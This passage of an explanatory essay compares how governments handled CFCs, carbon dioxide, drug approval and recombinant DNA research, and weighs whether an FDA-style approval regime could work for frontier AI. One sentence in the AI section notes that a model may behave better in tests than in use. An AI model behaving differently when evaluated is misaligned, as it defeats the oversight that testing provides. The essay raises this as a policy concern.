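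The Montreal Protocol has not prevented all cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Investigators could find the source only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind of it.

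Coverage is still thin in much of the global South. At their November 2026 meeting, the members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reports that the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 to $1.69 billion.

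### The world without the Protocol

Atmospheric scientists have simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs. In the best-known "world avoided" study, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting gases grew by 3 per cent a year. In their model, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was destroyed by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. In the 2050s the stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the kind of ozone destruction seen over Antarctica, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed within about five years. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

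Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants. The extra ultraviolet radiation would have slowed plant growth, leaving 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in vegetation and soils by the end of the century. The resulting carbon dioxide would have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of about 1.7°C from the CFCs' own greenhouse effect.

These simulations represent the chemistry fairly well, but they probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved. They assume that production would have kept growing for decades even as the damage became obvious. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays by 1978, and the Antarctic hole would surely have led to further national rules. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) made a more cautious estimate, covering only years that had already passed. They found that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent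 larger by 2013, and that a similar hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

### When the ozone layer will recover

After production ends, old foams and appliances continue to leak the gases, and what has already been released takes a long time to leave the air. If a gas has an average lifetime of T years, the share of a release that remains after t years is e^(−t/T). CFC-12 has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so about 61 per cent of the gas that leaked from a refrigerator in 1976 is still in the atmosphere.

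The 2022 edition of the international ozone assessment projected that recovery would take decades. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and may revise those dates.

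The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Leaks of these gases and other industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade once the effects of space debris are included, which would push full recovery towards the 2070s.

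The size of the ozone hole in any single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. American government scientists attribute the change to an unusually strong polar vortex. They estimate that the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres, would have been about 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (NOAA, 2026).

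### Early warnings about carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface radiates. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. He expected the doubling to take many centuries and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar used weather station records to show that the land was already warming, and he too expected mostly benefits.

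The first official warning of harm came in 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers reported that burning fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000 and that the changes could be damaging to people. In 1979, a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, puts the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C.

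Oil companies were doing similar research. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected the projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 in internal documents and journal articles. They digitised the graphs and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Because a projection can be wrong about future emissions or about how the climate responds, they ran a second test that accounted for the actual change in greenhouse gases.

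Depending on the test, 63 to 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as the independent academic and government models of the time. Exxon's projections had an average skill score of 72 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Even so, in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such forecasts as based on unproven models or speculation.

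The study is good evidence that Exxon's public doubts did not match its own research, but it does not show that the company was hiding a discovery. Exxon's scientists published some of this work, and their figures agreed with those of university researchers. Climate scientists would have learned little if Exxon had released every document in 1985, but a public admission from an oil company might have made it harder for politicians to call the science unsettled.

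### The climate treaties

Governments signed the first climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992. It committed them to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Industrial countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this target was not binding.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits that would have reduced industrial countries' emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified it. Countries that missed their target were supposed to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, but they could avoid the penalty by declining a new target. Canada withdrew from the protocol in 2011.

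In the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country accepted the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it is not bound to meet the target. These terms attracted far more countries than Kyoto had, though the United States has since withdrawn twice.

Greenhouse gas emissions reached about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to the UNEP figures in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, too small a drop to show whether emissions have peaked. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Warming would be 2.6°C if governments carried out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their longer-term net-zero targets.

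UNEP now considers it too late to avoid passing 1.5°C by a substantial margin. On the most favourable path it assessed, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and might then fall. Emissions would have to drop by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges amount to cuts of 11 to 15 per cent, leaving a gap of about 18 to 20 billion tonnes in 2035. To return to 1.5°C afterwards, people would also have to take some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

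### Why governments acted faster on CFCs

The cost of substitutes probably mattered most. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compared official and academic estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated the Montreal Protocol's long-run benefits at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, which made it a determined negotiator.

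Sunstein cited estimates that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and produce only $12 billion in benefits. These figures depend heavily on how economists value damage far in the future and in other countries, and they predate the fall in the price of solar power. But they help to explain the Senate's vote, since American politicians expected to pay a lot for a treaty that did not limit China's emissions.

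CFCs also mattered less to their makers. They brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell more expensive substitutes to the same customers. It also worried that Congress might restrict American producers while European rivals kept selling, and in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. But in early March 1988 its chief executive was still refusing to end production. Later that month a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop. Oil companies have no comparable alternative because fossil fuels are most of their business, and some governments also depend on oil for much of their revenue.

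The supply of both CFCs and fossil fuels has been concentrated. A small group of chemical companies made almost all CFCs. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate climate lobbying, traced 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to 57 producers. Many of these producers are state-owned or protected by a government, so the difficulty of regulating them has more to do with their political power than with their number.

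People could also picture the harm from CFCs more easily than the harm from carbon dioxide. A satellite map showed the ozone hole, and voters in rich countries with many light-skinned people had good reason to fear skin cancer. Climate change affects poor countries and future generations most, and it worsens existing dangers such as heatwaves instead of creating a new one. Visibility seems to have helped but not to have been decisive. The first CFC bans came before anyone had seen a hole, and more visible climate damage in recent years has not led to emissions cuts as large as UNEP considers necessary.

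The Montreal Protocol was also easier to enforce than limits on carbon dioxide. Customs officers can check cylinders of refrigerant, but they cannot single out goods made with fossil energy, because almost all goods are. Copying the Protocol for another technology, such as frontier AI, would require something similarly easy to identify and restrict. Climate payments are also far larger. In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, more than a thousand times the Multilateral Fund's latest annual budget.

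### Whether ignorance caused the delay

Scientific ignorance explains why CFCs at first went unregulated. For nearly 40 years nobody asked what became of the gas, and the United States restricted it within four years of Molina and Rowland investigating the question. Later evidence also led directly to stricter rules. For example, findings from 1987 and 1988 helped turn a 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out.

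But governments acted on ozone while the science was still uncertain. The official estimate of future ozone loss fell by more than three quarters between 1979 and 1984, and they still agreed to a treaty in 1987. Charney's estimate of warming has held up much better. By 1990 the IPCC had reported that human emissions would warm the planet, yet annual greenhouse gas emissions have since risen by about half. If scientific knowledge had been the main obstacle, governments would probably have moved faster on climate than on ozone.

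Climate science arguably left more room for dispute than ozone science, because the upper end of Charney's range was three times the lower end and the worst effects lay further in the future. Companies with something to lose exploited that uncertainty, which reasonably explains public confusion in the 1990s. However, even 1.5°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide would have justified cheap measures such as a small carbon tax, which most governments did not adopt.

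Governments and firms lacked practical knowledge of how to replace fossil fuels at an acceptable price. They had also lacked practical knowledge of how to replace CFCs, and regulation helped produce it. When the Canadian company Northern Telecom had to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113, its engineers found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning. The company spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million.

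### What climate policy has changed

Something similar has happened with solar power, though it took longer. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market when panels were still expensive. Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production. The price of panels has tended to fall by about 20 per cent each time total installed capacity doubles. Capacity doubled roughly ten times between 2000 and 2022, which at that rate would have cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰), but the actual price fell further. In many places new solar and wind power is now cheaper than power from new coal or gas plants.

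Binding national policies have also worked in some places. Britain has cut emissions within its borders by about half since 1990 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. In 2026 it began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which is the closest climate policy has come to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

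When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C by 2100. It now expects 2.8°C. Policy and cheaper technology probably caused most of that fall, although changes in forecasting methods account for some of it. Progress has slowed recently. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in the 2026 report mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, as Mail & Guardian reports. Emissions from fossil fuels are still rising, and cheap solar panels do little to cut emissions from cement, aviation or cattle.

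### The four dates for each gas

| Date | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| First wide deployment | About 1935, in refrigerators | About 1850, with coal-powered industry |
| First credible warning | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1965, report to President Johnson |
| First binding rule | 1978, American ban on most CFC sprays | 1990, Finland's carbon tax |
| Substantial end of the harm | Not yet; expected between 2040 and 2066 | Not yet |

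The warning lag was about 39 years for CFCs and about 115 years for carbon dioxide. The decision lag was 4 years for CFCs and about 25 years for carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide figure depends heavily on which events count. It runs from 1965 to Finland's first carbon tax in 1990, and starting from Charney's 1979 report would shorten it to 11 years. However, Finland's tax was only about one euro per tonne, and the country produced a tiny share of world emissions. If the decision lag ends only when international limits took effect, it was 15 years for CFCs (1974 to 1989) and 40 years for carbon dioxide (1965 to 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol took effect).

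The recovery lag for CFCs will probably be 62 to 88 years, depending on the region. The ozone layer heals as chlorine leaves the stratosphere, but much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, and some for thousands of years. Ending emissions would roughly stop further warming, but temperatures would not come back down for many generations without large-scale removal of carbon dioxide.

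## Medicines and approval before sale

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to prove a product safe before selling it, as critics of leaded petrol asked its makers to do in 1925. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rule, and most rich countries now have similar ones. Approval before sale catches many harms before they spread, but also makes patients wait for drugs that would have helped them.

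A bad drug mostly hurts patients who chose to take it, so much of the harm isn't strictly an externality. The problem is that patients cannot judge what they are buying. The harm from thalidomide fits the definition of an externality better, because the drug injured children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

### The elixir of 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections. In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version for children, and its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet liquid related to antifreeze. The company did not check whether the solvent was poisonous. The solvent destroyed patients' kidneys, and the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) counts 105 deaths.

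The law did not require companies to test drugs for toxicity. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Massengill's only offence was calling its product an "elixir", a word the rules reserved for drugs containing ethanol. The FDA sent most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths.

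Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. Legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but the bill had stalled (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The deaths prompted Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The law required companies to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before they could sell it (USP, *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*).

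The new approval requirement was weak, because a drug automatically became legal to sell if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. Science History Institute's *The Woman Who Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions* says that companies often submitted testimonials from friendly doctors instead of data.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal marketed thalidomide as a sedative without side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American partner, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. It looked routine because Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, as Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago*.

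Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. She then saw a published letter from a doctor whose patients had developed pain in their arms and legs after taking the drug long term. According to Upworthy Science's *How One Doctor Single-Handedly Saved Thousands of Babies from Birth Defects*, she reminded Merrell in May 1961 that the applicant had to prove the drug safe, and she wanted evidence about fetuses in particular. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide that November, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severely malformed limbs.

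Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, with about 17 in the United States. Some of the American mothers had bought the drug abroad. Others had received it from doctors who had samples from Merrell for "investigation", which the law barely regulated.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices for drugs of doubtful value. His bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The law required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. It also removed the FDA's deadline and let the agency halt or change human trials.

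Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson's objection that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy that inspired it. They are right about the requirement to prove efficacy, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and Kelsey had already kept it off the US market under the 1938 law. Their objection is weaker against the law's controls on drug trials, because loosely supervised samples were one of the ways the drug had reached American women.

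| Date | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|
| First wide deployment | September 1937 | 1957, in West Germany |
| First credible warning | October 1937 | November 1961, for birth defects |
| First binding rule | June 1938 | October 1962, in the United States |
| Substantial end of the harm | November 1937 | About 1962 for new births; survivors live with their injuries |

The decision lag was under a year in both cases, compared with 47 years for leaded petrol. The victims were easy to identify, and Congress already had a bill ready. West Germany had far more victims than the United States but did not require drug makers to prove safety and efficacy until it passed a law in 1976.

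### How approval works

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients, typically by randomly assigning them to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The company submits the results to the regulator, which decides whether the company may sell the drug.

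Random assignment supplies the unexposed comparison group that Robert Kehoe's studies of lead lacked. Requiring approval before sale also produces the evidence early, because the company has to pay for the study before it can earn anything from the drug, and an unanswered question delays the product. Without a testing rule, the warning lag lasts until an outsider notices a problem and finds the money to study it. Companies also want to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will judge their next drug, which is often the source of most of their profit.

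Trials still miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including a case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approval, order further studies, and can change a drug's label or withdraw the drug. This part of the system is weaker because the company already has its approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

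### The drugs that never arrived

The best-known attack on the 1962 law is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall would have happened anyway, Peltzman built a model of drug introductions before the law, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period too, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

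Fewer drugs could still be a gain if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would soon give up on a useless drug, so its sales should drop within about four years. Sales of the pre-1962 drugs hardly dropped. He estimated that one year's new drugs had been worth $43 million to patients in their first year, with only $0.4 million wasted on drugs that didn't work. On balance, he thought the law cost patients $330 million to $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

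The weak point is the assumption that doctors find out when a drug doesn't work. Many patients recover on their own or feel better because they expect to, so a useless drug can keep selling for decades. When the FDA had experts review some 3,400 products that had entered the market under the 1938 law, it eventually judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. But many of those were combinations of older drugs, and Peltzman's main estimate covered only new compounds. He also checked the lists of drugs that expert committees had chosen for public assistance programmes. Older drugs were as likely as newer ones to be on the list in Illinois, and more likely in California.

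His estimate of the fall in new drugs is more reliable. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which suggests that other forces were at work, but a comparison with Britain supports his model. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. His model implied a fall of 66 per cent for the same years. The law very probably reduced the supply of new drugs. The dollar figure is much less reliable, and this paper left out drug safety altogether, so its estimate would not have included the benefit of preventing a second thalidomide disaster.

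### Drug lag and faster reviews

Other critics studied drugs that reached Americans years late, a delay they called "drug lag". Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none. The FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975. Untreated high blood pressure causes strokes, so some Americans almost certainly died because of the delay. British patients also faced the risks of new drugs first. Practolol, a heart drug launched there in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it from general use.

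FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that regulators have a reason to err towards delay. Newspapers can name the people killed by a harmful drug that the FDA approved, but those who die because it held back a good one look like ordinary victims of their disease. The article calls these unnoticed deaths an "invisible graveyard". With leaded petrol, nobody could identify the people the product harmed, and this benefited its sellers. Requiring approval before sale can replace a bias towards selling harmful products with a bias towards delaying useful ones.

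A shortage of staff caused part of the delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and use the money to hire reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2001 the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from more than two years to little more than one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. Carpenter and other colleagues found, however, that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had safety problems more often. Faster review was somewhat less careful, but on the 2008 estimates its benefits outweighed the harm.

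### How strict the test should be

Even if a drug does nothing, luck will sometimes make the patients who took it look healthier than those who did not. By convention, a useless drug may have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial. With a more lenient threshold, regulators would approve more useless drugs but reject fewer good ones. The FDA has several programmes that speed up reviews for serious diseases, but it does not mention relaxing this threshold in its published descriptions of them.

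Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gives the full model. It assumes that half of all candidate drugs work and that the rest do nothing except cause side effects, so the expected harm is:

½(N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½(N·c₂·β + γ·n·N·c₂)

Here N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number who take the drug in the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a good one is β. The harm from side effects, c₁, is 0.07 per patient on a scale where 1 is death. The severity of the disease, c₂, uses the same scale and comes from national data on deaths and disability. The last term is the harm from delay, since a larger trial takes longer, and the paper sets γ at 0.00004.

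Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and about 22,670 American patients. If 1,027 people take the drug in a trial with the usual 2.5 per cent threshold, the expected harm from a useless drug after the trial equals about 40 deaths (22,670 × 0.07 × 0.025). But the trial would miss a good drug 19 per cent of the time, for an expected harm equal to about 3,100 deaths. Relaxing the threshold to 27.9 per cent raises the expected harm from a useless drug to about 440 deaths and cuts the harm from missing a good one to about 200. The average of the two falls from about 1,570 to 320, while the harm from the trial itself stays the same.

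| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Under this model, the FDA is far too strict about drugs for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient about drugs for milder ones.

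The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Under that assumption, 22 per cent of drugs approved at the pancreatic cancer threshold would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, 72 per cent would be useless, and the best threshold would be stricter. The model also ignores how companies would respond to an easier test, which would give them a reason to submit weaker drugs and so lower the share of candidates that work. Even so, a single threshold for every disease can't be right, because the harm from waiting differs so much between diseases.

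### Whether AI could have a drug regulator

Approval before sale works for medicines because three conditions mostly hold. The product is well defined, since each pill sold contains the same molecule as the pills in the trial. The outcomes, such as survival or liver damage, can be measured. And the trial ends soon enough for the regulator to decide while the product is still worth selling.

Several prominent people want something similar for frontier AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023. In autumn 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, modeled on aviation regulation. Demis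 Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded testing body that would be voluntary at first, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the main attraction of the FDA model is control over market entry, because rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense.

General-purpose models do not fully meet any of the three conditions. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that this may change its risks. They also doubt that anyone can list the possible harms in advance, let alone assign them probabilities. A model may behave better in tests than in use. New uses keep appearing after release, so testing has no obvious end, and developers replace their leading models within months. Unlike a failed drug left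 on a shelf, a model can also be dangerous before it is sold, because someone could steal it and run it.

If nobody can say what "safe" means, approval may come to depend on an official's discretion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that the White House's nominally voluntary reviews had already become a form of licensing with no public standard. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them.

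These are strong objections to copying the FDA now, but medicines did not fully meet the conditions in 1938 either. Regulators and scientists developed the modern trial over the following decades, partly because companies needed approval. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that AI testing will develop the same way. A regime that tested only for a few specific dangers, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems, might be workable sooner. Passing those tests would provide little evidence about a model's other effects.

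## Recombinant DNA and mirror life

Drug regulators act once a company has a product to test. Biologists have twice tried to act earlier, before anybody came to harm. In 1974 they paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 2024 a group of biologists asked that nobody create mirror-image bacteria. In both cases the feared harm was an externality, because researchers would gain from a successful experiment while people outside the laboratory would share the risk of an escape.

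### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was making it with genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not say for certain that he and his staff were safe, so he paused the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

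By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it kept working as the bacteria multiplied. Other laboratories soon asked for their materials, and some wanted to try the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as being "really shocked" by this.

The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had a good deal to lose from a delay. The group admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and called for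 an international meeting to decide what to do next. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says every laboratory observed the pause.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most of the scientists agreed to end the pause under certain conditions. The main principle in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the containment for an experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible.

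The group proposed four levels of containment for recombinant DNA experiments. At the lowest, researchers had to wear lab coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed airlocks, showers on leaving and treatment for all waste. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only the lowest level, while most work with animal viruses needed the second highest. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. The group admitted that its first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive, and it wanted to start with strict standards that could be changed in light of later evidence.

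The Asilomar group also recommended using weakened bacteria that could hardly live outside the laboratory. Under the American rules that followed, only about one cell in 100 million of one grade of weakened *E. coli* could survive. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about ten alive. A ten-litre spill would leave 100,000, which helps explain why the group wanted to defer work with larger cultures that could make harmful products.

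The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into detailed guidelines, which took effect on 23 June 1976 for its own laboratories and everyone it funded. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies also adopted them and that most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, including one that would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was finished, but none reached the floor of either house. Some states and cities passed their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, in February 1977.

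### How the rules loosened

Experiments soon suggested that the danger was much smaller than scientists had feared. K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, survived poorly in the human gut. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less likely to infect the animals than the virus itself.

NIH first relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, after a long struggle to revise them that its director, Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in 1981 it exempted work with K-12. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, then proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to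 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions NIH funded.

The early rules slowed some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Genentech faced lighter rules because it built its gene chemically, and it made human insulin first. But human insulin was on sale by 1982, so the total delay was probably short.

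### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew each other. NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the later rules. Little money was at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, more than a year after the pause ended, and the Supreme Court did not allow patents on engineered organisms until 1980. The pause was also easy to accept because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months.

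Other voluntary pauses have had mixed results. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions so that Germany would not learn of them, but a team in Paris published its results anyway. In January 2012 influenza researchers stopped experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year, then resumed even though critics still thought the work too dangerous. A pause seems to hold best when everyone expects it to be short, which limits its use against a lasting danger.

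### What the scientists left out

The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Critics such as Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. NIH responded to some of this criticism by consulting lawyers, ethicists and environmental experts before it issued the guidelines. In December 1978 it added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

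In June 1982 the committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union had both joined, already covered such work. The Soviet Union was then running a large secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. An NIH rule would not have stopped it, since NIH had no power over Soviet laboratories. But because Asilomar focused on accidents, it did nothing about people who intended to cause harm.

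The narrow agenda probably helped 150 scientists reach agreement in four days, but it also postponed the question of altering human genes until doing so became easy.

### The gene-edited children

CRISPR, a tool that biologists developed in 2012, made it much cheaper to change a chosen gene. If a scientist edits an embryo, the child can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 leading biologists, including Berg and Baltimore, warned against making such edits in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

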